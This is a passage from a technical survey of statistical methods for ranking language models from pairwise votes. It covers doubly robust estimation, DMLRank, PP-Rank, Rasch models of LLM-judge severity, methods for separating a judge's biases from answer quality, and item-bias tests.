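Prompts within a stratum still differ, and the models may not have received the same mix of them. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each beats C on 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the prompts at four increasing levels of difficulty. The evaluator groups the two lower levels as "easy" and the two upper levels as "hard". Within each stratum, three quarters of A's prompts come from the harder level, while three quarters of B's come from the easier one.

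A's win rate is then 65% on "easy" prompts and 25% on "hard" ones, while B's is 75% and 35%. Standardising to equal shares gives 45% for A and 55% for B, so B leads by 10 points even though it is no better than A. If 10% of A's prompts and 90% of B's were easy, as before, the unadjusted gap would have been 42 points. Using two strata therefore removes most of the bias, and the remaining 10 points are residual confounding.

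Finer strata would help if the evaluator could measure difficulty well. But difficulty ratings are imprecise, so some confounding would remain however many strata the evaluator used.

Fine strata also contain too few votes. The Arena release that Jung and colleagues analysed averages about 98 votes for each of the 1,378 possible pairs of models, or fewer than two per pair in each of their 53 topic categories. Adding five levels of difficulty would leave most combinations of pair, topic and difficulty with no votes.

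A stratum with votes on only one of the two models adds nothing to the Mantel-Haenszel ratio, because both of its products are zero. Standardisation fails because the other model has no win rate in that stratum to average. Suppose the evaluator split the 2,000 comparisons in the example into 1,000 strata of two, with the votes in each still expected to divide nine to one between A and B. About 82% of the strata would have votes on only one model. Dropping them would leave an unrepresentative sample of prompts.

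### Correcting a prediction with the votes

An analyst can fill empty cells by training a program to predict the verdict from the prompt and the pair of models, using votes on similar prompts. Averaging the predictions over all the prompts, as Prompt-to-Leaderboard does, gives a plug-in estimate of the win rate. Any systematic error in the predictions carries over into the ranking.

Doubly robust estimation adds a correction based on the actual votes. For models j and k, the estimated win rate of j is

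θ̂ = (1/n) × sum over all prompts i of [ μ̂(xᵢ) + (Sᵢ / π̂(xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is what the analyst has recorded about prompt i, and μ̂(xᵢ) is the predicted probability that j wins. Sᵢ is 1 if someone judged this pair on the prompt and 0 otherwise, π̂(xᵢ) is the estimated probability that Sᵢ = 1, and Yᵢ is the verdict. The bracket contains the prediction plus its error, with the error weighted by the inverse of π̂(xᵢ). Repeating the calculation for every opponent of j and averaging the results gives j's average win rate.

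The example shows how the correction works. Suppose a poor predictor ignores difficulty and gives A a 44% chance against C on all 2,000 prompts. The plug-in estimate is then 44%. On easy prompts A actually won 36 points more often than predicted, and on hard prompts 4 points less often. The correction is

[100 × 10 × 36 − 900 × 1.11 × 4] / 2,000 = 16 points

This raises the estimate to 60%. Now suppose the predictor is right, at 80% and 40%, but the analyst wrongly believes that every prompt had a 50% chance of going to A. The prediction errors average zero in each stratum, and they still do after the wrong weights are applied, so the estimate is again 60%. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is correct if either of the two models is right. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 44%.

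The correction still requires overlap, which means that π can't be zero for any kind of prompt. It also requires no unmeasured confounding, which means that among prompts with the same recorded x, the choice of which pair to judge is unrelated to which model would win. If a router also used the customer's history, and that history affects what the customer likes, an analyst without those records would get both the predictions and the weights wrong. Double robustness wouldn't fix this, because it only protects against a badly chosen formula.

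### DMLRank

Frauen and colleagues extend this approach from win rates to other ranking scores in DMLRank, whose name refers to debiased machine learning. They define a ranking score as

θ = average over prompts of F(μ(x))

where μ(x) contains the probabilities of every verdict for every pair of models on prompt x, and F is a function that turns them into scores. Choosing F gives average win rates, Bradley-Terry scores or rank centrality. An evaluator could also use a smoothed version of a model's lowest win probability against any opponent, to favour models without a clear weakness.

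The evaluator also decides how much credit each kind of tie earns. By default, DMLRank gives both models full credit when a judge answers "both good" and none when the judge answers "both bad". Under this default, if judges considered only correctness, a model's score against any opponent would equal the share of prompts it answered correctly. Ties on easy prompts would no longer hide a gap between models, as they do when counted as half-wins. But difficulty would affect every score directly, so correcting for unequal prompts would matter more.

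Statisticians call μ and π nuisance functions, because the analyst needs them only as a step towards the scores. DMLRank estimates both with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. It divides the prompts into groups and predicts the verdicts in each group with a program trained on the others, so that no prediction relies on the vote it will be checked against. The estimator is

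θ̂ = (1/n) × sum over prompts i of [ F(μ̂(xᵢ)) + sum over pairs of (S / π̂) × J × (Y − μ̂) ]

The new factor J measures how much the scores change when the predicted probabilities for that pair change. A pair that hardly affects the scores therefore needs little correction.

Correct weights protect average win rates from a wrong predictor better than they protect Bradley-Terry scores. Frauen and colleagues derive an error bound that includes both the product of the errors in μ̂ and π̂ and the squared error in μ̂. The squared error drops out for average win rates, because F is then linear, but it remains for Bradley-Terry scores. In the example, A's log-odds against C average 0.49 over the two kinds of prompt. The predictor that always predicts 44% gives −0.24, and the correction with exactly the right weights raises this only to 0.41.

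DMLRank's Bradley-Terry score also measures something different from Arena's. It is the average of a model's scores across prompts, whereas Arena fits one score per model to all the votes. The model with the higher average doesn't always win more often.

#### The LLM judge as an input

DMLRank can use an LLM judge without assuming that its judgements are correct. The program that estimates μ takes the judge's prediction as an input, along with the features of the prompt. It will use the prediction if that helps to predict human votes, and should learn to ignore it otherwise. The correction still uses only human votes.

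Frauen and colleagues tested this with simulated judges, made by adding random noise to the true probabilities. Less noisy judges led to more accurate scores. Random noise is different from a consistent preference for, say, long answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the program would work with a judge that has such a preference.

#### Tests with a known truth

In their main simulation, Frauen and colleagues generated votes on three models with known scores and repeated the analysis 100 times. The table compares the plug-in and corrected estimates for 1,000 prompts. Coverage is the share of runs in which the 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores.

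| Score | Error, plug-in | Error, corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

With 3,000 prompts, all the errors were smaller, but the plug-in intervals still contained the truth in no more than 15% of runs.

The simulation is a good test of whether the correction repairs imprecise predictions, but a weak test of whether the correction removes confounding, because the choice of pairs hardly depended on the prompt. Under the settings Frauen and colleagues list, the probability of judging a pair was always between 27% and 37%, so the weights ranged only from 2.7 to 3.7. In the example with models A, B and C, the weights range from 1.1 to 10.

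Another simulation added cycles to the preferences among four models, so that no set of Bradley-Terry scores could fit them. An estimator that assumed the Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate without cycles, but DMLRank's more flexible version did better with them.

DMLRank also includes a rule for choosing which pairs to send to judges. It favours pairs that people disagree on, that affect the scores most and that cost least to judge. In 50 simulated runs, this rule reduced the average error by 4% to 15% compared with random selection, depending on the score. These reductions are smaller than the margins of error on the averages, so the advantage is uncertain.

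#### Results on real votes

For the ranking of 20 models on 32,980 Arena prompts, the recorded features were the text's estimated toxicity, the turn of the conversation, and a 100-number summary of the words in the prompt. The plug-in scores were close to the corrected ones, but their confidence intervals had almost no width, which Frauen and colleagues consider a sign that the intervals are invalid. Replacing the word summary with OpenAI's text embeddings, which represent meaning, changed little. The pattern was similar in 2,396 human comparisons of six models on MT-Bench.

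Real votes come without true scores, so these results can't show whether the correction made the ranking more accurate. The features also have limited ability to correct for confounding, because word counts can identify a question about Python but are weak evidence of how hard it is. Each Arena prompt in the data has exactly one verdict, so the method can't correct for visitors who left without voting.

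### Fisher Random Walk

DMLRank estimates probabilities for every pair and needs each pair to have some chance of being judged. *Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) handles pairs that nobody compared. It assumes a Bradley-Terry model for each prompt, with scores θA(x) and θB(x) that vary by prompt, and estimates the average of θA(x) − θB(x) over a chosen domain, such as medical questions.

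As before, the analyst first estimates the scores with any flexible method, such as a neural network, and then corrects the result using the errors in predicting actual votes. If A and B have each been compared only with C, there are no direct votes between them, but the errors in predicting A against C and B against C contain the information needed for the correction. A larger set of models has many such indirect routes from A to B. Even when direct votes exist, using only those would discard the information in the indirect comparisons.

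To weight these errors, Zhang and colleagues imagine a walk from model to model along the pairs that judges have compared. The chance of each step is proportional to the Fisher information in the votes on that pair, which measures how precisely those votes determine the gap between the two models. For one vote it is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the models wins. A vote on an even match provides 0.25, and a vote on a match that one model wins 90% of the time provides 0.09, so the walk is more likely to step between closely matched models. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate reaches the best precision possible in large samples.

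To compute the weights, the analyst can estimate one function per model, called its potential, instead of one per pair of models. The weight on a pair depends on the difference between the two models' potentials. For 50 models, the analyst has to estimate 50 functions instead of 1,225.

The method can also be applied to a new mix of prompts. If code makes up 30% of the votes but 60% of a company's needs, code prompts get a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 0.57. The method resembles standardisation but uses a continuous description of each prompt instead of strata.

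However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the prompts for every pair come from the same distribution. The example with A, B and C violates this assumption, since A was compared with C mostly on hard prompts and B mostly on easy ones. Well-estimated scores would still account for difficulty, but the correction relies on weights derived for a mix of prompts that all pairs share. The method therefore suits votes from random pairing better than logs from a router.

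Zhang and colleagues report that simulations and evaluations of real language models support the method's accuracy and efficiency. Only the simulations can test for bias directly.

### When earlier votes decide the next pair

Platforms often choose pairs of models based on the votes so far, for example by showing the leading models more often. Sargent and colleagues developed prediction-powered ranking, or PP-Rank, for votes collected this way. It estimates the Bradley-Terry scores that would fit best if every pair counted equally on a fixed population of prompts. These target scores stay the same when the platform changes how it chooses pairs.

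PP-Rank combines human votes with an LLM judge's predictions on many prompts that no person has judged. For the win rate of one pair, the estimate is approximately

λ × (average prediction on the unjudged prompts) + (1/T) × sum over the pair's battles of (Y − λ × prediction) / π

T is the total number of battles between all models, π is the probability with which the platform chose this pair at that moment, and λ is the weight given to the judge's predictions. Suppose the judge predicts that A will win 70% of the time on both sets of prompts, but people prefer A only 60% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70% + (60% − 70%) = 60%. With λ = 0.5, it is 35% + (60% − 35%) = 60%. The judge's bias towards A cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once.

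Changing λ therefore affects only the precision. PP-Rank sets λ to the value that minimises the variance, which is near 1 for an excellent judge and near 0 for a useless one. In large samples, adding the judge can't raise the overall variance above that of human votes alone.

Sargent and colleagues tested the method on about 64,000 prompts with answers from 10 models. Ten LLM judges supplied the predictions, and a separate reward model replaced the human voters. The reward model could compare every pair of answers on every prompt, so the true scores were known. Each of 1,000 trials used 10,000 simulated votes and another 30,000 prompts that had only predictions.

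The table shows how often the 90% confidence interval for the gap between two models contained the true gap, for whichever pair had the lowest rate. PPI++ is an earlier method that combines predictions with votes but doesn't weight by inverse probability.

| Policy for choosing pairs | Votes only, unweighted | Votes only, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
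| Mostly closely matched pairs | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

Weighting made little difference under the 2024 rule because that rule picks pairs almost evenly. Under the top-five policy, 90% of the battles were between leading models, and each pair outside the top five got about 22 of the 10,000 votes. Under every policy, the intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true value for the worst pair.

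The judge's predictions also improved precision. Under the top-five policy, PP-Rank's squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted votes alone, and it recovered the exact order of the 10 models in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for weighted votes. In a smaller experiment, the best model was correctly identified with confidence in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs for that purpose raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

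These gains may be smaller with human voters. A reward model is itself a language model, so its preferences may match the judges' more closely than people's would.

The experiments also test unequal numbers of votes per pair, not confounding by prompt. None of the policies depended on the prompt, so every pair of models received the same mix of prompts. PP-Rank's formula allows π to depend on the prompt, and with the correct probabilities it should also correct the example with A, B and C. It can't correct for a mix of prompts that changes over time, because it assumes a fixed population. Sargent and colleagues leave to future work the case where preferences change over time.

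They also asked how much human voting a judge can replace. They proved that if the chance of choosing a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator can converge to that pair's win rate at the usual speed, even with help from a judge. In another simulation, with models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, they used the judge's extra precision to show expensive models less often. At about the same overall precision, this cut costs by 53% with a perfect judge but by only 14% with one halfway between perfect and useless.

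### Showing one answer and recording another

All these methods need someone to compare two answers. Most chatbot users see only one, but the chatbot could have given them another because language models generate text partly at random. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose using this randomness as a natural source of small experiments. Each user reacts only to the answer shown, and the system records at least one other answer it could have shown, along with that answer's probability relative to the one shown.

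They want to measure how a feature of the answer, such as friendliness or the inclusion of facts, affects an outcome such as how long people keep using the service. In their example, a chatbot answers both homework questions and questions about relationships. If students are more engaged and also get more facts, including facts will seem to increase engagement even if it has no effect.

Suppose that half of the questions are about homework and half about relationships, and that the system can show a factual or a less factual answer to each. It shows the factual one 90% of the time for homework and 20% of the time for relationships. Whichever answer they see, 80% of users asking about homework and 40% of those asking about relationships are satisfied. The satisfaction rate is then 72.7% for factual answers and 44.4% for less factual ones, a difference of 28.3 points, even though the type of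 answer has no effect on satisfaction. Weighting each user by the inverse of the recorded probability of being shown the answer they saw gives 60% for both.

The analyst doesn't need to know which questions were about homework, because the recorded probability already reflects whatever information the system used. This is the main advantage over DMLRank, which has to estimate the probabilities from recorded features when they aren't known. Athey and colleagues show that their approach identifies causal effects even when unrecorded traits affect both users' preferences and the answers available to them.

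It identifies the effect of friendlier answers as the system actually writes them, including the effect of anything that tends to accompany friendliness, possibly extra length. That is useful to a company deciding whether to make its chatbot friendlier, but it doesn't show whether a friendlier tone would help if everything else stayed the same. An ordinary win rate differs from a length-adjusted one in the same way.

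Collecting the data is fairly cheap. Many providers can return the probability of each token in an answer, so the system can request a second answer and compare the two probabilities, which roughly doubles the cost. If a provider doesn't supply probabilities, the analyst can generate several more answers to the same question and count how many have the feature.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to models by generating an answer from each, showing the user one at random with a recorded probability, and measuring how the user responds. Users would judge each answer without seeing the other, so a side-by-side display couldn't exaggerate differences in style. But satisfaction with one answer is a different estimand from a preference between two, and differences between users would add noise that a direct comparison avoids.

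The logs never contain a user's reaction to the unseen answer, so they aren't enough to check whether an estimate is right. Checking for bias would take a simulation with known reactions, or a separate experiment that assigns the answers by a fixed random rule.

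## Can a judge's leanings be separated from the quality of the answers?

Stratification and weighting change how much each verdict counts but don't change the verdict itself, so a judge's harshness or liking for bullet points still affects the weighted results. Exam boards have long had the same problem with essay markers, and psychometricians address it by estimating each marker's severity together with the quality of the essays.

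### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, extends the Rasch model from right-or-wrong answers to ratings on a scale. Suppose that judge r scores answer i on dimension d, such as clarity, from 1 to 5. For each step from a score of c to the next one up,

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θi − ρr − δd − τc

Here θi is the quality of the answer, ρr is the judge's severity, δd is how hard it is to score highly on the dimension, and τc is the threshold for that step. Raising a judge's severity by 1 divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7 at every step.

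Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the only dimension has a strictness of 0. A lenient judge (strictness −1) scores answer X (quality 0.5), and a strict judge (strictness 1) scores answer Y, which is slightly better (quality 1). The log-odds of a 4 instead of a 3 are 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 1 for X and 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 for Y. The log-odds at all four steps determine the average score each answer would get over many ratings.

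| | Quality | Severity of its judge | Average score from that judge | Average score from a judge of severity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.5 | −1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Answer Y | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

X leads by 1.2 points in the raw scores. Once severity is removed, Y leads by 0.4.

The analyst doesn't know the severities in advance and has to estimate them from answers that both judges scored, or from other judges who connect the two, so the overlap condition applies to judges too. Without such links, the ratings would fit equally well if both judges had a severity of 0, X had a quality of 1.5, and Y had a quality of 0.

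### What cancels when one judge compares both answers

In a preference comparison, the same judge sees both answers, so severity drops out:

(θA − ρ) − (θB − ρ) = θA − θB

A leaning towards a style or a family of models doesn't drop out. Let f be 1 if an answer has the feature the judge likes and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the strength of the leaning. The log-odds that the judge prefers A are then

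θA − θB + λ × (fA − fB)

If A's answers are better than B's by 0.4 in log-odds, a neutral judge prefers A's 60% of the time. If only B's answers have the feature the judge favours, and the strength of that leaning (λ) is 0.6, the log-odds fall to −0.2 and the judge prefers A's answers 45% of the time. Self-preference is a leaning of this kind, where the feature is that the judge wrote the answer.

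If model B's answers always have the feature the judge favours, the judge's leaning adds the same amount to B's advantage in every comparison with a model whose answers lack that feature. A Bradley-Terry regression then includes that amount in its estimate of B's quality.

Position bias is easier to remove, because the evaluator can vary the order of the answers. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate position effect for each judge within the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the judge's votes determine both this effect and the model scores if comparisons connect all the models and, for example, the judge has seen at least one pair in both orders. The resulting scores reflect the judge's preferences with the position effect removed, which may still differ from people's preferences.

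### How constant is a judge's severity?

A judge's severity cancels out in a comparison only if it is the same for both answers. Three studies from 2026 fitted many-facet Rasch models to LLM judges' ratings and found that severity often varies. All three used ratings of single texts, so their figures show how judges mark but don't measure errors in a preference ranking.

#### Hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They estimated how hateful each comment was from the human ratings, then held those values fixed while estimating the severity of nine LLMs on 70 of the comments. A severe rater here is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful.

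All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

An LLM's severity also depended on which group a comment was about. Using 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of LLM and target group, and 82 of the 126 adjustments differed significantly from zero. Every LLM flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. These adjustments would not cancel out if a judge compared two comments about different groups.

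Reversing the order of the ten questions made most of the LLMs more severe, and the effect was significant for the four least capable. It nearly halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful answer.

#### Essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered an audit of essay marking, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Twelve LLMs each marked 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's marks doesn't change the correlation.

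The human marks came from essay-correction websites, so they may not be a reliable baseline, but the spread between the LLM judges doesn't depend on them. Eleven of the LLMs also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked. The LLMs' severities covered 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two people differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will usually cover a wider range than two, but the LLMs' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times as large.

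Severity changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions would see scores fall even if its students wrote just as well. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five updates Sunkavalli tested, though he had expected only severity to change.

The judges also appeared to compress the scale. On the Brazilian essays, they gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this is regression to the mean, since an essay with a very high human mark has probably been marked generously. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by grouping them by one human marker's scores and comparing the judges' scores with those of the other marker. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, showed no compression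 on the third and stretched the scale on the fourth. Compression would make two essays look closer in quality than they are, but it wouldn't change which one scored higher.

Correcting for a judge's severity helps when the mark itself matters. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting an average can't fix. Sunkavalli also predicted that the correction would change which judges agreed best with people. Any changes were no larger than chance could produce, although the test could have missed small ones.

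#### Summaries

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines the disagreements that remain after removing differences in judges' severity. Eight people and 17 small open-weight LLMs rated 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the LLMs' ratings. For each summary and dimension, they then calculated the average distance between the ratings and the corresponding Rasch model's predictions, which they called the residual hardness.

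People and LLMs agreed somewhat on which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all on residual hardness (0.09). With only the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for residual hardness. For consistency with the source article, 75% of summaries were harder than the LLMs' overall median and 51% were harder than people's. For coherence, the figures were 35% for LLMs and 57% for people.

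Three or eight ratings per summary measure residual hardness imprecisely, so noise must explain some of the low correlation. Noise is less likely to explain the opposite patterns on consistency and coherence.

### Why agreement may be shared bias

When evaluators have no human verdicts, they often check one LLM judge against others. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If they all make the same errors, for example because they all favour long answers, a unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges with the same bias won't improve it.

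Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that an evaluator may not be able to tell from scores alone whether judges agree because of quality or because of a shared leaning. Suppose every judge gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for a long one. If correct answers are as common as long ones, and correctness is unrelated to length, the scores will have exactly the same pattern as if every judge gave 1 point for correctness and 2 for length. The evaluator can measure each answer's length and account for it, but needs other evidence to tell whether the remaining agreement reflects quality.

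### What happens when the judge changes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested how far a second judge can replace human votes. Unlike the three rater studies, it concerns preferences. In a preregistered experiment, five LLM judges from three developers re-judged 4,000 Arena battles between nine models. Each judge saw every battle with the answers in both orders, and the battle counted as a tie if the judge chose a different winner the second time. The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of the 33 pairs of models in the sample.

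| Judge | Pairs ordered differently from the human ranking, out of 36 | Significant winners found for the 23 pairs | Winners matching the human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 23 | 22 |

Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with people about single battles but still rank the models similarly. The judges did disagree with people about single battles, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the median correlation with the human ranking was only 0.67, and the prediction required more than 0.8.

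They also predicted that a winner would be more reliable if judges from two developers both found it, and tested this with the three cheapest judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of the winners found by one judge matched the human votes, and 90% of those found by two did. This supported the prediction, but the whole improvement came from screening out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on a winner for all 23 pairs, and 22 were right, which is no better than either judge alone. When either was paired with Luna, the two judges agreed on a winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 were right. An evaluator with no human votes wouldn't know whether two agreeing judges were like Haiku and Flash-Lite or like Haiku and Luna.

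Their next hypothesis was that a judge would need at most twice as many verdicts as people to reach the human result. For the typical pair, this held for every judge except Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. But even the largest samples, of up to 100 verdicts, didn't reliably reproduce the human result for 6 pairs with Sonnet, 8 with Opus and 16 with Luna, probably because the judge was biased on those pairs.

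Finally, Han and Kim expected judges to disagree with the human voter on the same battles. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each chose a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. This confirms the hypothesis but doesn't prove shared bias. Each battle had a single voter, and if that voter made an odd choice, all three judges would disagree with it. When Han and Kim pooled the votes for each pair of models, so that odd choices mattered less, all three judges picked the wrong winner for only one pair.

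The judges' leanings towards developers were large. Flash-Lite favoured its own developer's models over other developers' by 19 percentage points more than people did, and Opus by 17 points more. Haiku marked down its own developer's models. Luna had no clear preference for OpenAI's models but scored Anthropic's 25 points higher than people did. A judge may therefore not be neutral even if its developer has no model in the ranking.

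The benefit of a second judge depends entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. That may explain why Luna did so badly. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they call logistical reasons. "Right" here means only that a judge agreed with Arena's voters. Haiku agreed with them more closely than the larger Claude models did, perhaps because the larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation.

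### Inferring hidden biases from the scores

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate shared bias from quality using only the judges' scores. They assume that quality is one of several hidden influences on the scores, and they loosely call the others "confounders".

CARE measures how strongly each pair of judges' scores is related after accounting for all the other judges. It splits these relationships into direct links between a few judges, as might exist between two versions of one model, and patterns that many judges share. It treats the strongest shared pattern as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that pattern. CARE-Tensor, a variant for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, finds three groups of judges that are related to one another only through the hidden influences behind the shared patterns. It estimates those influences from how the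 three groups' scores vary together.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small LLM judges. On the six datasets of ratings, the main version had a lower error than every other method. Its largest improvement was on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, where its error was 26.8% lower than with majority voting. But a plain average of the judges' scores also did much better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than with the average. On Arena votes, the main version predicted the winner 58.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the average.

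A version of CARE did best on five of the six classification and preference datasets, but it wasn't always the same version. On SHP, which contains preferences between Reddit replies, CARE-Tensor was the most accurate method at 69.5%, while the main version was the least accurate at 54.3%. An evaluator without human verdicts would have had trouble knowing which version to use.

CARE depends on quality being the strongest influence that the judges share. If a panel responds more to length, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that most favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which shared influence is quality when this is a risk.

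### Testing the judges with altered answers

Shin and Sala, who also worked on CARE, test the judges' reactions directly. Their method, VoirDire, changes the formatting, wordiness or order of the answers while trying to keep their quality the same, and has the judges score both versions. A change in score indicates that a judge is reacting to the surface feature.

VoirDire uses these changes twice. It first reduces the part of the scores that changes most when an answer is altered. It then chooses weights for the judges so that the combined score varies a lot between different answers but little between two versions of the same answer. Suppose padding raises judge 1's scores by 2 points and leaves judge 2's unchanged. The first step halves judge 1's scores at half strength and removes them entirely at full strength, along with any information they contain about quality.

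If padding raised both judges' scores by 2 points, the same step would remove what the two scores have in common, which may be mostly quality. VoirDire therefore works only if judges differ in how much they react to surface features relative to quality, because otherwise no weighting of their scores can separate the two.

The method also requires alterations that leave quality unchanged. If a rewrite meant to remove padding also removes a useful warning, VoirDire will treat the judges' lower scores as bias. Shin and Sala check the rewrites automatically, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes many of them, and the checks could miss a small loss of meaning.

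| Dataset | Average of the judges | CARE, better version | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (error) | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| Arena votes (accuracy) | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 preferences (accuracy) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Toxic comments (accuracy) | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |

VoirDire did best on 11 of Shin and Sala's 12 datasets, and CARE did best on the collection of toxic comments. On the Yelp reviews, VoirDire's error was 26.8% lower than CARE's. The comparison favours VoirDire somewhat, because Shin and Sala used a validation set to choose the alterations and tune the method, while CARE normally uses only the judges' scores. VoirDire also corrects only for the features that someone thought to alter. An evaluator can easily change an answer's formatting, but a leaning towards one developer's way of reasoning is much harder to test this way.

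### Using a few human votes

Cai and colleagues use human votes to correct the LLM judges. After removing position effects, they identify a few patterns in the judges' preferences, such as the ranking the judges broadly agree on and the main ways they differ. They then look for the combination of these patterns that best fits the human votes.

This takes fewer votes than ranking the models from scratch. With n human votes on N models, a ranking based on the votes alone has an expected error of about (N − 1) / (2n). Error here means how much worse the ranking predicts human votes than the true scores would. If the method combines d patterns, the error is about d / (2n) plus a fixed amount, Δ, for any human preferences that the patterns can't express. For 20 models and one pattern, the LLM judges help as long as n × Δ is less than 9. If Δ is 0.01, they help up to about 900 votes, after which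 human votes alone give a more accurate ranking.

Since Δ isn't known in advance, Cai and colleagues use the human votes to determine how much to rely on the LLM judges. They tested the method on three sets of human preferences with more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges, and report that it needed few human votes to produce rankings close to the human ones. The method estimates what voters prefer, so if people and LLM judges both favour long answers, the corrected ranking will too.

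## Can tests for item bias find prompts that favour some models?

Prompts can favour some models even when the judges are fair, for example if one developer's models saw a test's questions during training. Exam boards check their questions for a similar problem, called differential item functioning (DIF). A question, or "item", shows DIF if one group of test-takers is more likely to get it right than another group of equal ability. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces this definition to a 1979 paper by Scheuneman.

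To test for differential item functioning (DIF), the analyst has to compare models of equal ability. A difference in average results isn't enough to show DIF. If 80% of one developer's models pass an item and 60% of another's do, the first developer's models may just be better overall.

### Bias that is constant and bias that varies

One way to do this is to sort the test-takers into ability bands, compare the groups within each band and pool the results with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. Another is logistic regression:

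log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × ability × group

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, explain that DIF is uniform if the item favours the same group at every level of ability. In that case, β₂ in the formula differs from zero and β₃ is zero. If β₃ also differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform.

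The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose 60% of developer X's models pass an item in both the lower and upper ability bands, while developer Y's pass rate rises from 40% in the lower band to 80% in the upper. X leads by 20 points in the lower band and trails by 20 in the upper. With equal numbers of models in each group and band, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1, which suggests no bias.

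In large samples, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so test designers also look at their size. By a common convention, an odds ratio of about 1.53 marks moderate DIF and 1.89 large DIF. If one group has a 50% chance of passing, an equally able but disadvantaged group would have about a 40% chance under moderate DIF and 35% under large DIF.

### When the total score is itself biased

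Nobody can observe ability directly, so analysts usually match test-takers on their total score, which includes any biased items. Suppose X's and Y's models are equally able and would normally answer 60% of a 100-question test correctly. But 40 of the questions leaked into X's training data, and X's models get 85% of those right. Their total is then 36 + 34 = 70. The analyst will match them with stronger models from Y, which score 70 by getting 70% of both the fair and the leaked questions right. The 60 fair questions then seem to favour Y by 10 points, and the leaked questions seem to favour X by only 15 points instead of 25.

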